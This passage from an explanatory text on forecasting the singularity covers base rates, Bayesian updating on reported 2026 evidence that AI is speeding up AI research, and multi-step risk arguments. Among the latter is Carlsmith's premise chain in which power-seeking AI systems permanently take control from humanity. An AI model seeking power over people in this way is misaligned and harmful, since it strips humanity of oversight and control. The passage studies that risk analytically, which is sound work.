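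His remedy is to choose a more realistic chance of success in the first trial, 1/N, using whatever is known about similar projects. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success in the next m trials after n failures is

m/(N + n + m − 1)

This is Laplace's rule when N is 2. When N is 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4%. The years of failure also matter less. Under Laplace's rule, 64 failures cut the chance for the following year from 1/2 to 1/66, but they cut a starting chance of 1/300 only to 1/364, because someone who starts that low never expected success so soon.

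Davidson calls the result a "semi-informative prior", meaning a starting probability that uses some general knowledge but ignores the details of AI research. He draws on four reference classes to choose the first-year chance:

| Reference class | Suggested chance in the first year | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
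| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more aggressively below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The conjectures have the best data, but proving one is not much like building AGI. The most relevant class consists of 11 successful technologies and discoveries, with a median completion time of 75 years. It leaves out failures, which Davidson tries to correct for in his conservative estimate. He settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central figure of 1/300, and says that people could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

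A calendar year is a poor unit for counting trials when research effort keeps changing. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have ever done. If that total grows by 11% a year, a year contains about ten trials. If it grows by 4.3%, the average growth rate of American research effort from 1930 to 2014, a year contains about four. AI research has grown unusually fast, so it has more trials per year than a typical field. His third definition is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power ever used to develop an AI system. Computing has become much cheaper and developers have spent far more on it, so this definition gives many trials before 2036.

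He uses percentage increases because nobody knows even roughly how much research or computing AGI requires. If the answer could be ten times the present amount or a million times, each further doubling is about as likely to be enough as the one before. His results for AGI by 2036 are:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
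| A 1% increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To combine them, he gives each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and reserves the last 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduces the weight on versions of the model that made AGI likely before 2020. His central estimate is about 8% by 2036, and other choices he finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%. He prints many results to two significant figures for the reader's convenience but doesn't think precision beyond one is meaningful.

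This reweighting counts heavily against Laplace's rule. Under the rule, the chance of 70 years without success was only 1/71, or 1.4%. With a first-year chance of 1/300, it was 81%. A forecaster who gave the two versions equal weight in 1956 should now give Laplace's rule a weight of about 2%. Its 12% estimate for the next ten years is therefore too high if calendar years are the right unit, though counting researchers or computing power instead can bring the estimate back up to a similar level.

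The model's obvious weakness is that research doesn't consist of separate trials with the same chance of success. Davidson replies that the trials are only a convenient way to describe a probability distribution over the total time, research or computing that AGI will take. He also tested a version in which several steps must be completed in sequence. This version makes success much less likely in the early years, but after about 50 years the two versions give probabilities within a factor of two of each other, if both assign the same chance of success to the first century and nobody knows how many steps remain.

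His model deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving, which he acknowledges some people will consider the most important evidence.

### Growth modes and the impact of AI

Forecasters can also get a base rate from a broader kind of event that has happened before. In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson used changes in the growth rate of the world economy. He fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three modes of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode multiplied output a few hundredfold, and each grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson took this as weak evidence that a new mode might appear within a century, with an economy that doubles in days instead of years.

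The estimate also depends on whether we count changes per year or per doubling of the economy. Two changes of mode in about 10,000 years is one per 5,000 years, or a 0.2% chance per decade. But if a mode typically ends after output has grown a few hundredfold, there is about one change per eight doublings. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, so the chance per decade is about 5%. Two cases are too few to establish which unit is right.

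Hanson's reference class fits the version of the singularity in which the world becomes unrecognisable. A new growth mode would count even if AI had nothing to do with it, and AI research could speed up enormously for a while with little effect on the growth of the whole economy.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, uses reference classes for a later question: what superhuman AGI would do to humanity once it existed. His figures therefore say nothing about when it will arrive. For the chance of human extinction within 50 years, he gives:

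| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted mean | Weight in his overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% | Largest |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% | Second largest |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% | Far smaller |
| AI systems to date | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% | Far smaller |
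| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | Almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% | Far smaller |

His overall mean is about 4% using an ordinary average, but 0.03% using a geometric mean, which gives very low estimates much more influence. The choice of averaging method alone changes the answer more than a hundredfold. For the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control, his overall means are 16% and 26%.

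Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough, and it needs checking before anyone relies on it. He gives AI's future share of the economy a mean of 30.5% and a minimum of 34.3%, but a mean can't be lower than the minimum. The work is mainly useful for showing which comparisons lead to which conclusions. Comparing AGI with the arrival of humans gives more reason to worry than comparing it with asteroids.

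### The reference class problem

Any single event belongs to many classes, and events of its kind may be more common in some than in others, a difficulty the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described in the first half of the twentieth century. He recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That works for insurance, but the narrowest class for the singularity is past singularities, and there have been none. Every wider class includes cases that differ from the singularity in ways that may matter.

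Freitas-Groff's calculations produce very different base rates from the same facts about extinct animals, depending on the reference class. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them. If humans are the right comparison for superhuman AGI, the base rate of extinction is 50%. But the other great apes are intelligent too, and none of them is known to have wiped out another species. Dividing the 50% by the eight living species of great ape gives 6%, and dividing it by about 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

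The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects other views of probability as well as the view that defines it as a frequency. A person who treats probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which features of a case her belief should depend on. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues similarly that every probability comes from a method that simplifies a situation and then makes a prediction from the simplified version. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably using data on women with a particular gene mutation. Other doctors might have grouped her with different women and given her a different number. A forecaster of the singularity can't check, as doctors can, whether the frequency in a group stays stable from one set of cases to the next.

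People can abuse this freedom by choosing a class that supports what they already believe. A sceptic can class the singularity with failed prophecies of the end of the world, while a believer can class it with powered flight and nuclear fission. Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps responding with a new class. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor claim that no suitable class exists for AI catastrophes.

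Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that a spread of frequencies helps to establish a reasonable range. The spread also shows what someone has to assume to reach an extreme answer. For example, counting from 1956 gives 12%, while counting from early civilisation with every year equal gives 0.1%. To get a weighted average of the two below 1%, a forecaster would have to give the 1956 count a weight of 7% or less, and would need to state her reason for doing so.

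The forecaster should therefore choose several classes and their weights before she calculates the result, and publish all of them. With invented weights of 50% for years of AI research (which gives a probability of 12%), 30% for years of industry (4%) and 20% for growth modes measured in doublings (5%), she gets about 8%. If she swaps the first and last weights, she gets about 6%. Readers can then recalculate the figure with other weights or add any important class they think she left out. The small gap between 8% and 6% doesn't measure her full uncertainty, because all three classes might be poor guides.

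### Updating a base rate

A base rate leaves out most of what people know about AI. A forecaster can add this evidence with Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds from the base rate by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't.

A probability of 10/81 means odds of 10 to 71. If some piece of evidence is three times likelier when an intelligence explosion is coming within ten years, the odds become 30 to 71, and the probability becomes 30/101, or 30%. The two more defensible starting points from Laplace's rule give:

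| Starting point | Before the evidence | Likelihood ratio of 3 | Likelihood ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since the start of industry | 4% | 11% | 28% |
| Years since the start of AI research | 12% | 30% | 58% |

The choice of likelihood ratio now matters about as much as the choice of reference class. Even impressive evidence can have a ratio close to 1. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost exhausted the benchmark 15 months later. People who expect AI to improve steadily without an explosion would also have expected this rapid progress, so it should hardly change the odds.

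Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is more relevant, because an intelligence explosion requires it.

### AI research on AI in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research its own AI system, Claude, does. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The 26% that Chan and colleagues cite for August is the share of work at AL4. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based these ratings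 on internal records, including Slack messages.

The share of the work AI does differs from the speedup it produces. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, since AI also helps with much of the rest, or smaller, if researchers spend the time they save checking its output.

Direct measurements of speed have given mixed results. The nonprofit METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that open-source software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025. In a later experiment, some of the same developers were about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited developers were about 4% faster, but both results were compatible with no gain. METR suspects that the true gain is larger, because some developers and tasks that would benefit most from AI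 didn't enter the experiment.

People's own estimates are higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2, and their speed by a factor of 3. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains are this large, and its earlier experiments had found such self-reports unreliable. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that individual researchers at Anthropic probably gain more than a factor of two from coding agents. He applied standard economic assumptions to the company's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI.

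Faster individuals don't necessarily make the whole company faster, because experiments still need computing power and time. Anthropic argued earlier in 2026 that its employees' productivity gains were nowhere near enough to double overall progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quotes the company's estimate that doubling progress would take gains roughly ten times as large as those it had observed. Redwood found this implausible. If employees really were four times as productive, ten times that would be 40 times, but Redwood thought speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough to double overall progress.

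METR's later investigation of Anthropic supports a higher figure than the company's estimate implied. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. In a report published on 5 November 2026, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says this estimate is based on benchmark scores, which had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It thought the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

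The finding surprised some well-informed people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

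There are also good reasons for caution. The benchmarks measure tasks that are easy to check, so their results may overstate real progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the published report, so outsiders can't check the conclusions properly. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement, saying the details could help other developers go faster (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR doesn't accept payment for its work, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it access to their models and that its own researchers disagreed about some of the findings.

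### Choosing a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 10 requires that a doubling by late 2026 be unlikely unless an explosion is coming within ten years. Even if a coming explosion made the doubling certain, the chance of a doubling without one could be no more than 10%. But an explosion in 2034 might have few visible effects in 2026, so the doubling isn't certain even if an explosion is coming. If the chance of a doubling is 50% when an explosion is coming, it has to be 5% when one isn't.

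That is hard to defend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The pace of progress therefore nearly doubled once before, and Epoch AI links this to the change in method, not to automated research. METR does attribute most of the latest acceleration to AI, so the latest acceleration is stronger evidence than the one in 2024. But AI could double the speed of research and then run into bottlenecks.

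The possibility of error lowers the ratio further. Suppose a true doubling has chances of 50% and 5%, a ratio of 10, but the investigation also has a one-in-ten chance of reporting a doubling when there wasn't one. The chances of seeing such a report are then 55% and 14.5%, and the ratio is just under 4.

A ratio near 1, on the other hand, would mean that the evidence was about as likely if no explosion were coming, which is hard to reconcile with the predictions of people who doubted that AI would speed up research much. A reasonable estimate of the evidence's probability might be 45% if an explosion is coming by 2036 and 15% if it isn't, for a ratio of 3. Someone more impressed by METR's findings might choose 60% and 10%, for a ratio of 6, and someone less impressed might choose 40% and 25%, for a ratio of 1.6. Starting from 4% and 12%, a ratio of 3 gives 11% and 30%, while the full range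 of ratios and starting points gives 6% to 46%. The estimates behind these ratios are judgements, and the evidence doesn't narrow them further.

The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence several times. The automation index, the rise in merged code and METR's investigation mostly describe the same company, using the same models, in the same year. If she gave each a ratio of 3 and multiplied them as though they were independent, the combined ratio of 27 would raise her probability from 12% to 79%. Similarly, if she started from a version of Davidson's model that counted AI systems as researchers, her starting probability would already include part of the effect.

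A single doubling of the pace of progress is still far from squeezing years of progress into months. The next question is whether each gain in speed makes the following one easier. In July, METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper that models whether this feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. METR's investigators saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but they weren't confident, and their view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

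If Anthropic's pace doubled again within a year, while training compute grew no faster than before, that would be much harder to explain without a strong feedback loop. A likelihood ratio of 10 for the combined evidence would then be reasonable. If progress instead fell back to its earlier rate, and this was one third as likely with an explosion on the way as without one, the slowdown would cancel a ratio of 3 and return the forecaster to her original probability.

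## Multi-step arguments and the chance that the argument is wrong

A forecaster who uses a base rate treats the singularity as a single event. She can instead break it into steps, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. This makes her reasoning easy to inspect, because a reader can dispute one step and accept the rest. But the result depends heavily on how she divides up the event, and the whole argument may be wrong in a way that none of the steps covers.

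### Multiplying the steps

The range of roughly 1 to 50 percent in Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* is for moderate people. For the same three steps (human-level computers, rapid self-improvement, an unrecognisable world), he also gives the widest ranges he thinks a reasonable person could defend, which are 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the first two and 0.2 to 0.9 for the last. The product then runs from

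0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002

to

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or from 0.2% to 73%. The lower end moves easily. If he had allowed 0.1 for the last step as well, it would be 0.1%. When a commenter argued that superintelligent machines would very probably transform the world, so that the last step should start at 0.5, Nielsen said he wouldn't quibble much with the resulting 0.5%. Both ends also describe unusual people, since only someone who is as sceptical as Nielsen allows at every step gets 0.2%. The midpoints of his ranges give 14%.

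Another commenter worried that this method would give a substantial probability to anything nobody can check, such as a teapot in space. Nielsen replied that a teapot in orbit around Saturn is a poor comparison, because people know a lot about how it would have to get there. Few spacecraft have gone to Saturn, their weight limits are very tight, and engineers would notice an extra object on board. A range as wide as 0.1 to 0.9 is appropriate for a step only when nobody has that kind of knowledge.

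Longer chains magnify small differences between estimates:

| Probability of each step | Three steps | Six steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 22% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 12% | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 26% | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 53% | 35% |

Few people could explain why an unprecedented step should have a probability of 0.7 rather than 0.6 or 0.8. Yet over ten steps, assigning each step 0.6 gives a final probability of 0.6%, while assigning each 0.8 gives 10.7%, about 18 times as high.

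### A ten-step estimate

The best-known long chain is by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for a contest at Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the probability somewhere between about 10% and 45%. "Transformative AGI" here means AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and that companies have already deployed at scale. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

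| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
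| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The running cost of AGI matters most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think it 80% likely that an AGI will need between 1/10,000 and 10,000 times the computing power of a human brain. They estimate that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and they expect it to improve at most about a hundredfold within 15 years. On those assumptions, AGI can be cheap enough by then only if it needs much less computing power than a brain.

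Allyn-Feuer and Sanders both expected stunning progress in AI over the next 20 years, and Sanders worked at OpenAI. They admitted that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that their steps were general enough to cover many routes and that they had estimated each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does, but would also face more regulation and a higher risk of war.

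The second assumption is a useful reminder that success at one step can make a later one harder, but it doesn't justify the precision of the result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten figures have the same product as ten steps of 58% each, and ten steps of 79% would give 10%, the bottom of the judges' range. They consider the probabilities needed for 10% unreasonably high and may be right on some steps, but the disagreement amounts to about 20 percentage points per step.

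Their figure is also not the probability of an intelligence explosion. AI systems could automate AI research without any robots, and they could be worth using at far more than $25 an hour, since AI researchers earn far more than that.

### A six-step estimate

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results for its future. The systems he has in mind are better than the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. His six premises are:

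| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
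| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised this to over 10%. The update doesn't include new figures for the premises, but greater confidence in the first premise can't explain the whole increase, because even certainty about it would raise the product to only 7.9%. He must also have assigned a higher probability to a later premise, or to routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

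He calls his numbers unstable and asks readers to treat them as tentative. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also says that his friends and colleagues are mostly people who worry about AI, which may affect his judgement in ways he can't correct. He gives numbers anyway because he thinks they communicate his best guess better than a phrase like "significant risk", and because they help people disagree productively. For example, someone who accepts five of his premises and rejects the third can work out what follows. He adds that people's actions are bets about the future whether or not they state the odds.

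Both estimates were made before METR found a speed-up at Anthropic. That finding should raise anyone's probability for Carlsmith's first premise and for the first two steps of the 2043 chain, but it is weak evidence about robots, chip factories or a war over Taiwan. Even if those two steps were certain and the others stayed the same, the product would be only 1.7%. Neither deadline has passed, so neither forecast has been resolved.

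### Extra steps and missing routes

One of Nielsen's commenters proposed an extra step between the second and the third: the new machines have to care about the physical world, and not retire into virtual worlds of their own. Nielsen answered that this changes nothing. If the world can't become unrecognisable without the extra step, call it B′, then

P(C given B) = P(C given B′) × P(B′ given B)

is true by definition, so the two new factors must multiply to the old one.

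He is right about the mathematics, but the commenter was describing how people estimate probabilities. Someone who thinks 0.2 to 0.9 is a reasonable range for any uncertain step will, after splitting a step in two, give that range to both parts, and the range for the pair becomes 0.04 to 0.81. The lower end of Nielsen's overall range would fall from 0.2% to 0.04% without any new evidence about machines. To keep a step at 0.5 after splitting it into two equally likely parts, a forecaster has to give each part about 0.71, and people are often reluctant to go that high. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy.

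People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, which Carlsmith lists as a separate bias. Suppose a forecaster thinks machine intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to improve. In the easy case, each of ten steps has a 95% chance, and in the hard case 45%. Before any of them has happened, she would give each step 70%. Ten factors of 70% make 2.8%, but the true answer is

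½ × 0.95^10 + ½ × 0.45^10 = 30%

The two figures differ because each success is evidence for the easy case. Once the first step has succeeded, the second has a 79% chance, and once the second has succeeded, the third has an 86% chance. If she keeps using 70% for each step, she underestimates the event's probability by a factor of ten.

A chain also leaves out any route to the event that skips one of its steps. Another commenter told Nielsen that machines might transform the world without becoming much cleverer than people, because software can be copied quickly and run fast. The midpoints of Nielsen's ranges give a 25% chance that computers reach human intelligence but don't rapidly improve themselves. If we assume, for illustration, that such computers would still have a 20% chance of making the world unrecognisable, this route would add five percentage points to the 14% from the main one.

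Carlsmith accepts that his 5% is a lower bound for this reason, and says he would add a percentage point or two. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, leaving out the one about strong incentives. In the six-premise version, he gives strong incentives and the difficulty of safety a joint probability of 80% × 40% = 32%. In the shorter version, he gives the difficulty of safety alone 35%. The extra three points cover worlds where safety is hard and somebody builds the systems without a strong incentive, perhaps out of scientific curiosity. His overall estimate is again about 5%, which is mildly reassuring, although he admits that he was used to thinking in six premises by then.

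Short arguments aren't necessarily better than long ones, because a one-step forecast can hide how many things have to go right. Listing only routes to an event can also mislead, because the estimate rises with every route the forecaster thinks of. Five independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 41% chance that at least one happens. The forecaster can check for both errors by estimating the event's probability directly, then with a few steps, then with many, and looking for the reason when the answers differ.

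### A distribution for each step

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by the health economist Alex Bates, argues that forecasters should multiply whole distributions rather than single numbers. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in an argument based on Carlsmith's premises, assuming AGI has been invented. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%, so in this group, splitting the question into steps lowered the answer only a little.

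Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second and so on, and multiply them. After 5,000 repetitions, slightly more than half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure, the geometric mean of the results, is 1.6%. The essay concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

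Most of the products are small because a single very low answer keeps the product low, even when the other answers are high. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1%, and a final step at 100% doesn't raise it. The product is high only if all the answers are high.

Bates took the method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of alien civilisations although simple estimates suggest there should be many. The method works well for that puzzle because the question was how surprising it is to see none. If a coin toss decided whether there were ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but seeing none would be unsurprising because there was an even chance of it.

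A forecaster of AI risk usually needs the probability of the event, which is a different quantity. Suppose an argument has two steps, and each is equally likely to have a true chance of 10% or 90%. The product is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with equal chances. In three cases out of four the risk is below 10%, and the median is 9%. But the probability that the event happens is the mean:

(1% + 9% + 9% + 81%) / 4 = 25%

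Multiplying the average chance for each step gives the same answer, since 50% × 50% = 25%. This holds whenever the steps vary independently, as they do by design in Bates's simulation. Spreading out the inputs then changes the median but not the mean.

The simple mean of Bates's 5,000 products is about 9.6%, six times the headline figure of 1.6%. It is lower than 18.7% because that figure also uses a different kind of average, the geometric mean of odds, which was higher than the simple mean in this survey. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from the choice of averages, and uncertainty about the steps isn't in itself a reason to lower the probability.

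Mixing different respondents' answers at random also lowers the mean. Suppose one respondent gives 20% for each of six steps and another gives 90%. Their overall probabilities are 0.006% and 53%, with a mean of 27%. Shuffling their answers produces mostly imaginary respondents who give 20% for some steps and 90% for others, and the mean drops to 2.8%. In Bates's survey, keeping each person's answers together raises the mean from 9.6% to about 17%, close to the figure that the simulation was supposed to correct.

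Even the claim that the risk is probably under 3% needs care, because the simulation recombines the opinions of 42 self-selected people. The spread in its results reflects how much those people disagree, and it isn't a set of possible worlds with known probabilities.

### Mean, median or geometric mean

The geometric mean of the odds has serious defenders as a way to combine several people's forecasts. A forecast of 0.01% instead of 1% can lower it substantially but would hardly change a simple mean. The geometric mean also did better than the simple mean and the median in two large comparisons of forecasts.

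The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging probabilities instead, using the example of two experts who give a claim a 1% and a 10% chance. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 3.2%, while the simple mean of their probabilities is 5.5%. If exactly one expert is right and nobody can tell which, 5.5% is correct, because the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. If each expert has seen different evidence, neither figure is necessarily correct, and the geometric mean may be the better guess.

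Simple means also have the advantage of adding up across time periods. Suppose one expert gives an intelligence explosion a 1% chance before 2035 and a 9% chance in the ten years after that, while another gives 9% and 1%. Both put the chance over the two periods combined at 10%. The simple mean is 5% for each period, which adds up to the same 10%. The geometric method gives 3.1% for each period, or about 6% in total, which is lower than the 10% both experts gave.

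For a single decision whose result depends on whether the event happens, the mean is normally the right number to use. In the two-step example, a contract that pays $100 if the event happens is worth $25. Someone who sold it for $9, the price based on the median, would lose an average of $16 per contract. The mean is also the right number for a government deciding today whether to pay for a precaution, because the precaution is worth buying if its average benefit over all the possibilities exceeds its cost.

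The rest of the distribution matters when there is more than one decision to make. If a yearly risk is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, the mean is 10%, and a planner who applied that figure every year would expect a 35% chance of getting through ten years safely. The real chance is 55%, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero in every year. The distribution also shows what research could be worth. Bates recommends finding out whether the risk is high or low before choosing a strategy, which is good advice if researchers can finish in time and the answer would change the plan.

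### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these calculations assume that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what happens when it might not be. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument about it is sound. X can happen in two ways, either with A true or with A false, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of one times the chance of the other given the first. Therefore

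P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A calculation supplies only P(X given A). Suppose it gives a catastrophe a chance of one in a million, the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1% chance if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. Making the calculation more exact, or proving that the risk is one in a billion if the argument holds, would leave the answer almost unchanged.

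A 1% chance of a serious flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding or copying.

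Errors can enter at three levels. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing about radioactive heat. The model may leave something out even though the theory is right. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected lithium-7's contribution. Or the calculation may contain a mistake, like the mismatch of imperial and metric units that destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999.

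The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. Physicists once put the risk that a particle accelerator in New York would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. The argument did have a gap. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't survived. Two researchers noticed and repaired the gap after the accelerator had been running for five years, and their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original.

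The formula's weak point is P(X given not A), since an argument's failure doesn't make its conclusion false. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that this term is the hardest to estimate. It is negligible for an event with no plausible cause, such as a dropped pencil destroying the world, however bad the argument is. For an intelligence explosion, a forecaster can use the probability she would give without the argument, such as one based on base rates.

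Applied to the 2043 estimate, the formula changes the result considerably. Suppose a reader gives the ten-step argument a 90% chance of being sound, and would put transformative AGI by 2043 at 20% if it weren't (both figures are invented). Then

0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.4%

which is six times as high as 0.4%. She can be very impressed by the argument and still not accept its answer.

The chance that an argument is wrong also limits very high probabilities. If an argument makes an intelligence explosion 99.9% likely, but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the explosion has an even chance of happening if it is, the total is 95%. More evidence for the individual steps could not raise the total above that unless it also made a flaw less likely. The same reasoning applies to Vinge's claim that the singularity will happen if it can, and to any proof that it is impossible. Middling estimates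 hardly change. If an argument gives a probability of 20%, with a 1% chance of a flaw and an even chance of the event if there is one, the total is 20.3%.

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to their own paper. They suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance they are wrong, in which case people should accept calculated probabilities of risks at face value. If a report's estimate is one in a billion and their method gives one in a million, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

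To justify a more extreme probability, a forecaster needs a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. Safety studies of the Large Hadron Collider, a later and more powerful accelerator, took a similar approach, giving separate reasons why any black holes it made would be harmless. Arguments about the singularity are seldom independent in this way. If two of them rely on the same estimate of how quickly more research improves AI, and that estimate has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, the chance that both fail is at least 5%.

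## Probability words, official scales and how readers understand them

When telling others how likely something is, most people prefer verbal probabilities (words or phrases such as "may", "unlikely" or "probably") because they feel more natural than numbers. But a writer and a reader can agree on a word while having very different probabilities in mind. American intelligence officials discovered this problem in 1951, and several organisations have since tried to solve it by giving each word an official range of percentages.

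### "Serious possibility" and "fair chance"

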